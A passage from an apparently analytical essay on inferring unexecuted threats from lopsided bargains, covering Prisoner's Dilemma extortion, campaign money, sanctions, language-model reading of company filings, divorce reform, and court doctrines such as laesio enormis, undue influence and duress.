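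If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of every 11. A then averages about 3.73 and B about 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over the punishment payoff. B can't do better against this strategy, since anything that lowers A's score also lowers B's. If B always defects, both get 1. Even when B always cooperates, the extortion lowers their combined score to 5.64 a round, from the 6 they would share if both always cooperated. Each increase in the extortion factor adds less to A's best possible score. As the factor grows, that score approaches 4.33 and B's falls to 1, at which point B has no reason to cooperate.

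Press and Dyson distinguish between a victim that only adjusts its behaviour to improve its own score and one that realises the extortioner might change strategy. The second kind of victim can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for a lower extortion factor. This only works if the extortioner is paying attention.

Average scores alone can't show that A used such a strategy. If the players can't make side payments, a weighted Nash solution with a disagreement point of (1, 1) and a weight of 9/11 for A gives the same scores, 3.73 and 1.91. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* also points out that the repeated game has many ordinary equilibria when the players expect to meet for long enough, and that one player gets more than the other in most of them.

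### Recognising extortion from the moves

An enforcer with a record of every move can infer more than one who sees only the final outcome. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, estimate how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then find the extortion formula that best fits these frequencies. This gives an estimated extortion factor and an error, the sum of the squared differences between the observed and fitted frequencies. A factor above 1 with a small error is grounds for suspecting extortion.

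Both the estimated factor and its error matter. In a tournament of 204 computer strategies, the method estimated a factor of 3.002 for a strategy whose true factor was 3, and 10.007 for one whose true factor was 10, with errors near zero. It also estimated a factor of 16 for Win-Stay Lose-Shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, but the error was 1.24, so the formula described that strategy's behaviour badly.

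Short records are less reliable. Knight and colleagues show 20 rounds between an extortioner with a factor of 2 and an opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection. The extortioner's strategy is to cooperate half the time after a round in which only it cooperated, but it did so after only one of five such rounds. Its observed frequencies do not fit the exact definition of an extortion strategy. But the closest formula has a factor of about 1.94 and an error of only 0.04, so the approximate method would still have worked in this match.

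A more fundamental difficulty arises when the victim gives in completely. If B always cooperates, the record doesn't show how A responds to defection, and that response is the threat. Knight and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with a reasonable guess, and they use the player's overall rate of cooperation. For the strategy in the table above, this would mean assuming that A cooperates 64% of the time after mutual defection, when it actually never does. The estimated factor would be 2.4 instead of 3, and the error would rise from zero to 0.41. The errors of three pure extortion strategies in the tournament averaged about 0.02, so an enforcer who used them as a guide could clear A because B had always given in to its threat. Knight and colleagues also suggest observing the players in a noisy environment, where occasional mistakes would show how A responds to defection.

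Human victims often resist, and their resistance provides the missing evidence. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extortioners outscored every human opponent, but people refused to cooperate fully with them, and the extortioners earned less than generous players.

In Knight and colleagues' tournament, the three pure extortion strategies beat their opponents in about 86% of matches but finished only between 200th and 202nd in total score, mainly because they got stuck in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with one another and behaved extortionately towards some of the weaker ones. An enforcer who averaged a party's behaviour over all its partners could therefore miss the extortion, and should examine the party's dealings with each partner separately.

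Extortion can pay when one side has more power. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, a player in the stronger position could have a partner replaced. Of the 29 such players, 13 behaved extortionately and earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the others. The extortionate players' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The power to replace a partner is an outside option that many people would consider legitimate, so an enforcer who recognised the extortionate pattern in these players' moves would still have to decide whether they had done anything wrong.

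## What have studies of real unexecuted threats found?

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have a record of every move in a negotiation, so those studying unexecuted threats have looked for other evidence in campaign contributions, sanctions disputes, company documents and the effects of divorce laws.

### Campaign money

American interest groups seem to get large favours for small sums. Subsidies and import restrictions brought US sugar producers a net gain of more than $1 billion in 1998, but the industry gave only $2.8 million to political campaigns in that two-year election cycle. Some political scientists conclude that contributions don't influence policy much. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) propose instead that a candidate may support the sugar industry to stop it from funding an opponent. As long as the candidate complies, the threat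 costs the industry nothing and does not appear in the accounts.

In one of their examples, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses to support its policy. If she refused, she would lose the $2,000 and her opponent would get $10,000, so she offers as much support as an ordinary payment of $12,000 would buy. The weaker candidate knows that his rival will get $2,000 if he complies and $10,000 if he doesn't, so he offers $8,000 worth. The group has spent $2,000 and received $20,000 worth of support.

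The group doesn't always need to pay anything. Let p be the favourite's chance of winning, and let θ be the value to the group of the extra support that one campaign dollar buys. Giving the favourite another dollar brings in support worth θ × p. It also weakens the threat against the other candidate, whose rival now gets the dollar anyway, and this loses the group θ × (1 − p). Paying is worthwhile only if

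θ × (2p − 1) > 1.

If θ is 10, the group pays a candidate only if the favourite's chance of winning is above 55%. In a closer race, it gets support from both candidates without paying either.

Chamon and Kaplan use the model to predict that a group with a narrow interest will never fund both sides of a race. Instead of giving $2,000 to one candidate and $1,000 to the other, it could get the same support by giving $1,000 to the first and nothing to the second. They also predict that such a group will give mainly to candidates who are likely to win easily, whereas groups that care which party wins will give mainly in close races. A stricter legal limit on contributions would reduce a group's influence but might increase what it pays, because the limit weakens its threats.

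They tested the first two predictions on elections to the US House of Representatives from 1984 to 1990. They treated a political action committee (PAC), the usual vehicle for such contributions, as a special interest if each major party received between 25% and 75% of its money. Standard models predict that these groups will split their money equally in very close races. In races where the winner got 51% or less, only 7.4% of their money went to candidates whose opponents the same group also funded. In lopsided races the figure was 0.5%.

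| Average received per candidate (2010 dollars) | Winners with more than 60% of the vote | Candidates with 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| From special-interest PACs | $182,000 | $133,000 |
| From partisan PACs | $112,000 | $161,000 |

The figures per candidate slightly overstate the support for the theory, because a close race has two serious candidates. Special interests gave about $266,000 per close race, compared with $185,000 per lopsided one. The simplest version of the model predicts no payments in very close races. Chamon and Kaplan reply that such payments are consistent with the model if a group values the first small amount of support highly enough, and that groups may misjudge who will win.

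A more serious problem is that groups could produce the same pattern without threatening anybody. A company that only wants a friendly hearing from whoever wins would also back the likely winner and avoid funding the opponent, which could annoy the winner. The contribution data can't rule this out, because they don't include what the candidates did in return.

Chamon and Kaplan accept that explicit threats are hard to document, but they describe an apparent punishment of Democrats by the tobacco industry. After Democrats supported laws and litigation against the industry, the share of its PAC money going to them fell from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998, while the total rose almost fourfold. The industry's two main PACs kept giving mostly to candidates who won easily, which would be a poor way to change who won, so the shift was probably not just an attempt to elect more Republicans. The episode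 suggests that a threat to fund the other side could be credible, although in this case the industry actually spent the money.

They also calculate whether threats could have been large enough to explain the sugar industry's success. Eleven of its 17 PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that each could legally give a candidate over the primary and general elections. Together, these 11 PACs could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House winner. Multiplied by the 435 House seats, that is $48 million, 40 times what the sugar PACs actually gave in House races.

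This total counts the same money 435 times. That is legitimate if everyone complies, since a reserve that is never spent can back any number of threats. But the 17 PACs together had only about $800,000 in reserve, enough to punish about seven winners in full. If 20 members of Congress had refused together, the industry would have had to raise more money or leave most of them unpunished. The threat was therefore strong only if each candidate expected most of the others to comply.

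### Sanctions that nobody imposed

Governments often make threats in public, so researchers can count them. For a long time, however, most statistical work on economic sanctions covered only imposed sanctions, which usually failed. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, reports that about 35% of the 115 cases on the standard list were classified as successes. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He thought direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others.

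Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that such figures understate how well coercion works. A country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede when threatened. Sanctions would then fall mostly on countries that had already decided to resist, and most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. Drezner found strong support for this in data on sanctions with economic or regulatory goals. The opposing view is that sanctions rarely win significant concessions, and that governments impose them for domestic or symbolic reasons.

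Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, report success rates for both the threat and imposition stages, using a dataset of sanctions threatened or imposed from 1945 to 2005. They count a success when the target gave in at least partly.

| Stage | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 625 | 134 | 21.4% |
| Sanctions imposed after the threat failed | 285 | 93 | 32.6% |

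In the remaining 206 cases the threat failed and the sender did not impose sanctions.

Threats succeeded less often than sanctions, but this doesn't contradict Drezner, whose claim is about when the successes occur. Of the 227 successes, 134 (59%) came before any sanctions were imposed, so a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would have missed most of the concessions. The researcher would have misjudged the success rate by much less, because coercion that began with a threat eventually succeeded in 36% of cases, compared with 33% for imposed sanctions alone.

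Nooruddin looked for selection in another way, by modelling the decision to impose sanctions and their outcome together. In data on US sanctions since 1945, the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to succeed, with a correlation of −0.85. A target's determination could be one such factor. Morgan and Kobayashi estimated the same correlation at −0.98 in their own data, which is so close to the limit of −1 that there may have been a problem fitting the statistical model.

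Drezner's argument implies a strong negative correlation, but such a correlation also fits the opposing view. A government that imposes sanctions to satisfy voters at home may well do so where it has little hope of changing the target's behaviour.

Morgan and Kobayashi therefore tested the bargaining explanation more directly, using Morgan and Miers's 1999 model. In the model, the sender doesn't know whether the target is weak or tough. A weak target would give in once sanctions began, but it sometimes pretends to be tough in the hope that the sender will back down. The sender sometimes imposes sanctions to make this bluff risky. In the model, each side's choices should depend on the other's costs and on how much the other cares about the issue.

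Their results gave little support to any of the six predictions they tested. Threats over security issues worked less well, although the theory predicts that threats work better when the issue matters more to the sender. Senders were also more likely to impose sanctions that would be very costly to the target, while the theory predicts they would be less likely to, since a target that has defied such a threat is probably tough. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the two sides seem to take very little notice of each other, at least in the way the theory requires. They suggest that researchers look instead at how governments enforce sanctions law and how businesses adjust.

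The first of these results is less damaging than it looks. Morgan and Kobayashi counted an issue as important to the sender if it concerned military action, a territorial dispute or the supply of weapons to a third country, and they counted all three as important to the target too. Threats over these issues may have failed because the target cared a great deal, which any bargaining theory would predict.

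A threat also enters the dataset only if somebody recorded it. Morgan and Kobayashi left out sanctions with no recorded threat, and they think governments had probably made private threats in those cases. If a private threat worked, there would be no recorded threat and no sanction, so the case would be missing from the data. The true share of successes that come before sanctions could therefore be higher than 59%.

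### Reading company documents for threats

The effects of unrealised threats "are difficult to track, let alone measure", according to a Stanford University (2025) report on a project that tries to do both. The project's researchers use language models to search for signs of pressure in what companies tell their investors. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), the most recent account of the results, draws on 1.22 million analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results and take questions. For each type of policy, the models fill in 55 fields, including which country imposed it, which country it targeted and how the company responded.

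Their example of a threat involves ASML, a Dutch company that makes equipment for producing computer chips. The US government wanted ASML to stop certain sales to China, and threatened to extend American export controls to its products if it refused. In their model, a company complies if the demand would cost it less than the threatened measure. An outsider who saw only the lost sales would not know whether ASML had been coerced or had lost its Chinese customers to a competitor. Executives may give the reason on an earnings call.

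Clayton and colleagues therefore count a response only if the company attributes it to the policy. They would count the expansion of an American factory if the company said it was expanding to overcome problems caused by tariffs, but not if it mentioned the tariffs, reported strong demand and then announced the expansion. They call the result a "subjective causal effect".

In the April 2025 version of their paper, Clayton and colleagues presented measuring threats that are never carried out as their main contribution. Companies generally reported more effects from existing policies than from possible future ones, except in the months before Donald Trump's election in 2016 and around the 2024 election, when more companies said the threat of tariffs was affecting their plans. Companies also responded less strongly to possible measures than to existing ones, and more often said they were only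 monitoring the situation.

By June 2025, Clayton and colleagues still asked the models whether each measure was in force or only threatened, but their main results now concerned how companies respond to pressure in general. The 2026 results also focus on these responses. For instance, Chinese companies targeted by export controls tend to increase research and development. Pflueger (2026) presents updated figures in *Discussion*, in which these companies were about 37 percentage points more likely to report an increase than Chinese companies that were not targets. If the research produces substitutes for the restricted goods, it will reduce the harm that the next threat can do.

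Another part of the project estimates that harm without using any company's statements. The loss to a country that is cut off from a foreign supplier's goods in one sector is roughly proportional to

Ω × 1/(σ − 1) × −log(1 − ω),

where Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the sector, ω is the part of that spending which the foreign power controls, and σ measures how easily buyers can switch to substitutes. If the foreign power's control rises from 40% to 80%, the loss more than triples. If σ falls from 3 to 2, it doubles. Clayton and colleagues find that the United States does tend to use sectors where this loss is large when it applies export controls and sanctions to China. Kroszner (2026), in *Interpreting Language as Data, Historical Cycles, and Domestic Roots of International Policy*, suggests also studying the sectors that would have hurt and that governments did not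 choose, since domestic lobbying may explain the difference.

An enforcer could use a similar formula to estimate how much harm a supplier could do to a customer, and compare that with the harm needed to explain their deal. The estimate would show what the supplier could have threatened, but would not be enough to show that it made a threat.

#### Can the documents be trusted?

Kroszner's main objection is that executives may mention a policy for reasons other than its effects, such as to excuse poor results or to influence the government by exaggerating the damage. Kroszner would call the findings "reported linkages" instead of causal effects. Clayton and colleagues checked for this by comparing earnings calls with analysts' reports, and found similar patterns. This is somewhat reassuring, but analysts get much of their information from the same executives. Pflueger is more favourable and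 points out that statements on earnings calls are on the record and have legal consequences.

Manela (2025) worries that language models trained on recent text may recognise the forms of pressure that later became famous and overlook others. Manela asks whether this is why Brexit did not show up in the graphs, even though it could have led to tariffs between Britain and the European Union and the method is meant to detect threatened measures. Manela adds that human checkers have the same hindsight. Older sanctions datasets show European countries as the most frequent users of pressure and African countries as the most frequent targets, whereas the project's company documents point mainly to the United States and China. The selection of companies could explain this difference.

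Clayton and colleagues have since tested the models on documents with company names, dates and other identifying details removed. The number of reported future effects fell by about 10%, and reports of increased domestic investment fell by 41%. The models' background knowledge may therefore matter little for detecting a threat but considerably more for detecting some of the responses.

They also asked people to judge whether 500 documents from 2025 described a company affected by tariffs. Three language models agreed with one another on 94% of the documents, and the human answer matched theirs in 441 of those 469 cases. In the other 28, the models missed 23 effects that people had found and reported five that people had not. Correcting for these errors raises the estimated share of affected companies in 2025 from 37% to 44%. The check covered existing tariffs as well as threatened ones, so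 it doesn't show how well the models recognise a threat that nobody carried out.

Iacoviello (2026), in *Discussion of "Geoeconomic Pressure"*, objects that yes-or-no answers lose information, since "investment up" does not show how much a company invested or why. Newer models might also detect effects that older ones miss, so the results could depend on the date of the analysis. However, Iacoviello's own measure of companies' attitudes to tariffs, which uses a different model, closely follows the project's over time, and its changes are strongly associated with changes in actual investment.

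### Divorce laws and violence in marriage

In a marriage, the unexecuted threat may be to leave. Many American states once allowed divorce only if both spouses agreed or one proved the other was at fault. From the late 1960s, most began to let either spouse end the marriage alone. A spouse who wanted to leave no longer had to make concessions to get the other's consent, and so could expect a better outcome if the couple failed to agree. An abusive partner then had a reason to behave better, even if nobody mentioned divorce.

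States changed their laws in different years, so Stevenson and Wolfers (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, could compare changes in states that had adopted the reform with changes in states that hadn't. They found that female suicide fell by 8% to 16%, domestic violence fell by about 30%, and 10% fewer women were murdered by their partners.

These figures combine two effects. Some violent marriages ended, and some violent spouses may have stopped their abuse because their partners could now leave. Only the second effect involves an unexecuted threat. To isolate it, a researcher would have to follow couples who stayed together, and even then divorce might have removed the most violent marriages from the comparison.

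Later studies have found effects in opposite directions. *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law* (Brassiolo, 2016) found that violence between spouses fell after Spain made divorce easier in 2005. *Divorce Laws and Intimate Partner Violence* (García-Ramos, 2021) found that it rose after Mexican states introduced divorce at the request of one spouse. Violence may rise because abusers use more of it to stop their partners from using their new power to leave. Nash's formula rules this out because it assumes that the parties settle peacefully once the disagreement point has moved.

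If the reform did reduce violence within marriages, the spouse who threatened to leave was exercising a right, and the violent spouse was the one doing wrong. An enforcer who saw only that one spouse's position had improved after the reform could easily accuse the wrong person.

### What made each inference possible

None of these studies inferred a threat from a split alone. Each used something else in place of the missing threat.

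| Subject | Evidence besides the outcome | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign money | Which candidates each group paid, and in which races | Groups were buying access to likely winners |
| Sanctions | Records of public threats, including those that led to no sanctions | Governments impose sanctions for domestic reasons |
| Trade pressure | Companies' own explanations of what they did | Executives were making excuses or lobbying |
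| Divorce | Legal reforms on known dates, and places without them | Violent marriages ended |

Chamon and Kaplan came closest to relying on the outcome. They started from the $1 billion benefit that sugar producers received for contributions of $2.8 million, which resembles an excess over a reference split. They rightly didn't treat this as proof of threats, since the producers might also owe their subsidies to votes in a few farming districts. They used almost 1,700 House races to test whether interest groups spend their money as groups that make threats would. This test can support the claim that interest groups make threats in general, but it can't show that a particular group threatened a particular candidate.

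The divorce studies also measure an average effect. They have the best evidence that the disagreement point moved, because legislators changed the law for every couple in a state at once. An enforcer would want this before-and-after comparison, but it can't show which spouses changed their behaviour because they feared a divorce.

Only the sanctions data and the company documents can link a threat to a named party, and both include only threats that someone disclosed. Governments often want others to know about their threats, and a listed company has to explain falling sales to its investors. A small supplier that has given in to a private threat may have no similar reason to disclose it, and may have good reason to fear the consequences of doing so.

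## How do courts use a lopsided bargain as evidence of pressure?

A supplier that gave in to a private threat may ask a court to undo the deal. It may have no written proof of the threat, but it will have the contract, and an expert can usually estimate what the goods were worth. Judges have faced cases like this since antiquity and still disagree about how much a bad price proves.

### Half the just price

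Under a Roman rule that later lawyers called laesio enormis, or "enormous loss", a seller of land could get out of a sale at less than half the just price. The rule comes from two imperial replies to petitions, which Sirks, in *Laesio enormis again*, dates to 285 and 293. The earlier reply let the petitioner refund the price and recover land his father had sold cheaply, unless the buyer chose to pay the rest of the just price. The petitioner did not have to prove that the buyer had threatened or deceived anyone.

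The later reply went to a woman whose son had sold her land with her consent. In Westbrook's translation in *The Origin of Laesio Enormis*, she had to prove fraud by the buyer or an immediate fear of death or torture. A slightly low price was no ground for complaint, since buyers want a low price and sellers a high one, and they settle only after much wrangling. The reply ends with an exception for prices below half. Westbrook thinks the compilers of Justinian's law code probably added this exception in the sixth century, and scholars have long suspected that they altered the earlier reply as well.

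The rule's original purpose is also uncertain. Pennitz (2021) argues in *Zu Ursprung und Zweck der sog. laesio enormis* that it solved a problem of agency, because the father had sold his son's land. Westbrook traces the rule to a much older Near Eastern right to buy back family land after a sale forced by debt. Forfeited land was often worth far more than the debt, so a low price suggested that a "sale" was really a forfeiture. A seller who had received full value had no right to buy the land back, and contracts from ancient Susa recorded that the buyer had paid the "full price". If Westbrook is right, a low price was at first evidence of distress, and the Roman rule kept the price test without requiring distress.

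Versions of the rule survive in France and Austria. According to *Laesio Enormis* in Max-EuP 2012, an encyclopedia of European private law, a French seller of real property can rescind the sale if the price was less than five-twelfths of the property's value, unless the buyer pays the difference. Austria has kept the threshold of one half.

### The German presumption

Section 138 of the German Civil Code voids two kinds of lopsided contract. The first is extortion, where someone exploits another person's predicament or weakness, and the claimant must prove the exploitation. The second is a contract contrary to good morals, where the claimant must show a conspicuous disparity in value and at least one further circumstance, usually the benefiting party's reprehensible attitude. If the disparity is extreme, the court presumes that attitude.

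The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, gave the main explanation of this presumption in *BGHZ 146, 298* (2001). In 1990, an 82-year-old woman who had cancer and had suffered a stroke sold three plots of land with a house for 100,000 marks, a pension of 1,400 marks a month and the right to go on living there. By the buyers' own figures, they received land worth 441,660 marks for 224,000. After the woman died, her daughter sued to get the land back. The appeal court rejected the claim because the daughter could not show that the buyers had known how good their deal was.

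The Bundesgerichtshof reversed this decision. It reasoned that people rarely give away exceptional value unless they are in need or something else limits their freedom to decide, and that everyone knows this. A land buyer has usually learned enough about prices to notice an extraordinary bargain. Failing to notice one, or to wonder about the seller's situation, is at least grossly negligent.

The buyer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that both sides relied on the same mistaken valuation, that the property was unusually hard to value, that a rich buyer wanted the land at almost any price, or that someone had a sentimental reason for the deal. The buyers in this case pointed to a neighbouring plot on offer for 320,000 marks, but one of them admitted that he had not looked at it, and the daughter won the land back.

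The Bundesgerichtshof's *V ZR 155/24* (2025) confirms that, for land, the presumption now applies when one side's performance is worth at least 90% more than the other's. A woman separating from her husband had sold shares in a property that she valued at €276,000, in return for relief from about €55,000 of debt. The court sent the case back to the lower court to determine the values. If the disparity reaches 90%, the lower court must still weigh the presumption with the other evidence.

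The court did not need to find a threat in either case. The old woman's buyer would have lost the land whether he had frightened her into selling or only taken advantage of her illness. An enforcer whose mandate covers only threats could not adopt this presumption unchanged, because it would also apply to people who exploit desperation they did not cause.

### Why online auctions are different

In May 2012, a German seller put a used Volkswagen on eBay for ten days with a starting price of €1. A bidder entered a maximum of €555.55. About seven hours later, when there were still no other bids, the seller cancelled the auction because he had found a buyer elsewhere. The bidder claimed the car was worth €5,250 and sued for €5,249.

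In the Bundesgerichtshof's *VIII ZR 42/14* (2014), the seller in an online auction argued that the gap between the bid and the item's value made the contract immoral, and he lost. The court held that a very low bid does not by itself show a reprehensible attitude. Bidders come to auctions hoping for a bargain, and sellers accept the risk of a low price because competition may push the price above what they would otherwise get. This seller could have set a minimum price but chose not to.

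The decision makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Honest bidders often make very low bids, so a low bid is hardly more common among people who exploit sellers than among people who don't. A private sale of land at half its value is much harder to explain innocently.

In *4Ob135/07t* (2007), Austria's highest civil court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, released a man from his €4,010 eBay bid for a damaged old car worth €1,600 at most. He had refused to pay when he saw it. The seller argued that the buyer could have inspected the car first, but the court considered this irrelevant because under the Austrian rule, laesio enormis, the objective disparity is by itself the ground for undoing the sale. German courts instead treat the disparity as evidence of an attitude, so the setting can make it worthless as evidence.

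### Undue influence in English law

English judges use no fixed ratio. Their approach to undue influence comes mainly from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals involving wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, distinguished overt pressure, such as unlawful threats, from the abuse of a relationship in which one person has influence over another.

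The claimant normally has to prove undue influence. But the burden of producing evidence usually shifts to the other party once the claimant shows that they trusted that party with their financial affairs and that the transaction "calls for explanation". The worse the deal was for the claimant, the better the explanation has to be. In one of Nicholls's examples, an impoverished father had persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage their inheritance for his debts. The children had no direct evidence of pressure, but the father did not come to court to explain himself, and they won.

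Nicholls refused to drop the second requirement because courts would then have to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. He also thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for explanation, although she takes on a serious risk and receives nothing directly in return. Many wives have good reasons to sign, since the business often supports the family.

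The House of Lords set a much lower threshold for precautions. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the risk, usually by relying on a solicitor's confirmation. The bank doesn't have to find out whether her husband has pressured her. Nicholls thought such questioning would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive, and would outrage many wives. An enforcer could copy this by requiring independent advice before certain kinds of deal, without accusing anyone. The advice would help less against threats than against ignorance, because a person can understand a deal and still be afraid to refuse it.

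### Unconscionability in American law

The leading American case on unconscionable contracts is the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). Williams, who was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government, bought household goods from the store on instalment plans. Under the small print, the store spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. By 1962 she had paid about $1,400 for goods priced at $1,800. She then missed payments on a $515 stereo, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

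The D.C. Circuit held that courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, which it described as one where one party lacked meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Judges consider how the parties made the contract, including whether the buyer had a fair chance to understand it, and compare the terms with normal business practice. Many American courts let strong evidence of one element make up for weaker evidence of the other. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court for findings without deciding whether Williams's contract was unconscionable.

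In a footnote, the judges added that a one-sided bargain is evidence that the parties had unequal power. The inference is reasonable, but it makes the two elements, lack of choice and harsh terms, less independent than they seem. A judge who infers the lack of choice from the harsh terms and then cites those terms as a second reason counts the same fact twice.

### Duress requires a threat

Duress is the doctrine aimed most directly at threats, and a claimant can't establish it from the price. Tamblyn (2010), in *Contracting Under Lawful Act Duress*, describes the central case in English law, in which one party agrees to a contract to avoid something the other has threatened to do. A court can set the contract aside and order the return of any benefits if the threatened act is unlawful, such as violence, interference with the victim's goods or a breach of contract. Judges thus use an entitlement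 baseline, measuring the threat against the parties' legal rights.

Open Textbooks' *Duress by Threat* (2016) describes a similar rule in American law, under which a threat counts as duress only if it is improper and leaves the victim no reasonable alternative. A supplier's threat to withhold goods unless the buyer pays more than the agreed price is not duress if the buyer could get identical goods elsewhere. This fits the outside option principle, under which a buyer with an equally good supplier could ignore the threat.

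A victim, unlike an outside enforcer, can testify about what the other side threatened, but a victim who is still afraid may not want to. One advantage of a price rule is that the victim can sue without mentioning the threat.

### What an enforcer could borrow

| Doctrine | What the claimant must show | How the other side can respond | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman laesio enormis | A price below half the just price | Pay the difference | The seller gets the land back |
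| German presumption for land | One performance worth at least 90% more than the other | Offer an innocent explanation | The contract is void |
| Undue influence | Trust, and a transaction that calls for explanation | Offer an innocent explanation | The court sets the contract aside |
| Unconscionability | No meaningful choice, and unreasonable terms | Justify the terms or the process | The court refuses enforcement |
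| Duress | An unlawful or improper threat that led to the contract | Dispute the threat or its effect | The court sets the contract aside |

A numerical threshold is easy to apply, and traders can work out in advance whether a deal is safe. Because the legal thresholds compare the price with the market value, they are in one respect more informative than a 70/30 split of the surplus. If other buyers would pay the market price, a well-informed seller who is in no hurry has no reason to accept half of it, however patient or skilful the buyer is.

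However, these thresholds miss even quite severe threats. Suppose a court values Aruna's house at £60,000, the price at which she and Mohan would settle without a threat. The German presumption would apply below about £31,600, the Roman rule below £30,000 and the French one below £25,000. Under Nash's formula, Mohan would need a threat with a net harm of about £57,000 to reach even the German threshold. With a net harm of £40,000, he would get the house for £40,000. That is £10,000 below the lowest price Aruna would accept if free to refuse, but none of the three rules would apply.

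A second fact, such as a relationship of trust, allows a court to act on a less extreme bargain. In the earlier example, a share of 70 raised the probability of coercion to 26%, and a second, independent fact with the same likelihood ratio would raise it to 69%. Trust is not fully independent of generosity, though, because people give more to those they trust. This is a good reason for English law to require that ordinary affection or gratitude cannot explain the transaction. An enforcer looking for threats would need a different second fact, such as evidence that A had recently acquired the means to harm B.

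Shifting the burden of explanation makes sense because the party who did well usually knows why. An honest A can show the court the rival offer or cheap loan that strengthened its position. But some honest people can't document their reasons, particularly if the deal is old or the person who negotiated it has died.

Undoing a contract also harms an innocent party less than a fine or a prison sentence, so a court can reasonably act on weaker evidence. If a mistaken rescission is half as bad as a missed threat, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 33%, well below the 90% for a penalty.

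Rescission can still deter threats if the coercer loses the whole deal. Suppose A would get 50 without a threat and 65 with one, and rescission would leave A with nothing. The threat then raises A's expected share only if the chance of rescission is below 23%. The Roman buyer's right to pay the difference removes most of this deterrent. If A can keep the deal by going back to 50, A risks only legal costs by making the threat.

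### Do price rules punish good bargains?

The main objection is that buyers are supposed to look for low prices, and a rule that takes away the lowest ones penalises them for knowing the market or negotiating well. The Roman reply about haggling already makes this point. Judge Danaher, dissenting in Williams's case, added that shops which sell on credit to poor customers take large risks and price their goods accordingly. If courts stop enforcing such contracts, some of those customers may be unable to get credit.

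Defenders of price rules can answer that ordinary haggling seldom produces a price below half the market value, and that a buyer who loses such a bargain gets the money back and pays no fine. This defense is fairly good for land, where experts can estimate the value and other buyers exist. It is weaker under a rule like Austria's, where a careful buyer who sees value that the seller missed could lose the purchase despite doing nothing wrong. The German presumption at least lets that buyer explain.

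Neither version answers Danaher's point about credit. A high price may reflect the risk that the customer will not pay, and a judge who compares it with the price that reliable customers pay will find a disparity that pressure did not cause. An enforcer would have to adjust the reference price for that risk before treating any remaining difference as suspicious, and would risk making false accusations if it got the adjustment wrong.

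## Can a coercer disguise the split?

A Roman buyer who knew the law could pay slightly more than half the just price and keep the land. Anyone who knows how an enforcer will judge a deal can likewise adjust the split to pass, so a screen changes the splits it is meant to test.

Suppose the enforcer investigates every deal in which one side gets more than 60 out of 100, and A has a threat that could get it 70. If A would lose more than 10 from an investigation, it does best to take 60. The enforcer catches nobody, but A's excess over an equal split falls from 20 to 10, and B keeps the other 10. The threat may also become milder, because under Nash's formula A needs a net harm of only 20 to get 60, compared with 40 to get 70.

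The number of coercers caught is therefore a poor measure of how well a screen works. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for firms that rig bids for public contracts and know how the authority will test those bids. Under a suitable kind of test, firms that keep colluding adapt until they almost always pass, but the test can still reduce what they gain. An enforcer would learn more by comparing splits before and after it introduced the screen than by counting cases.

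A published threshold should also produce a cluster of deals at or just below 60. Ortner and colleagues cite two studies that found mergers bunching below the size at which they attract more scrutiny. But honest parties would stop at 60 too, so a cluster shows only that people are responding to the screen.

A coercer who can't control its share exactly has to aim below the level that triggers a fine. Suppose A can choose the average share it aims for, chance moves the result around that average with a standard deviation of 10, and the enforcer fines A 30 whenever it gets more than 60. A then does best to aim for 54, which leaves it with 45.8 on average after fines. If A made no threat and averaged 50, it would still lose almost 5 per deal to fines and keep 45.2, so the threat gains it only 0.6.

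### Spreading the gain over many deals

A gains as much from an excess of 2 in each of 20 deals as from an excess of 20 in each of two deals, but the smaller excess is much harder to notice. If each deal varies independently with a standard deviation of 10, the average of the two deals lies 2.8 standard errors above the reference split, while the average of the 20 deals lies only 0.9 above it. If A keeps taking an excess of 2 for 400 deals, the average lies 4 standard errors above the reference, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

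An enforcer who scores the whole relationship therefore limits how much A can take from each deal. The table shows the most A can take while keeping its average within 2 standard errors of the reference.

| Number of deals | Largest excess per deal | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 89 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 |

These figures assume that the deals are independent. If 65% of the variance persists from deal to deal, as in Grennan's data on stents, an average excess of 2 over the reference across 400 deals is only a quarter of a standard error.

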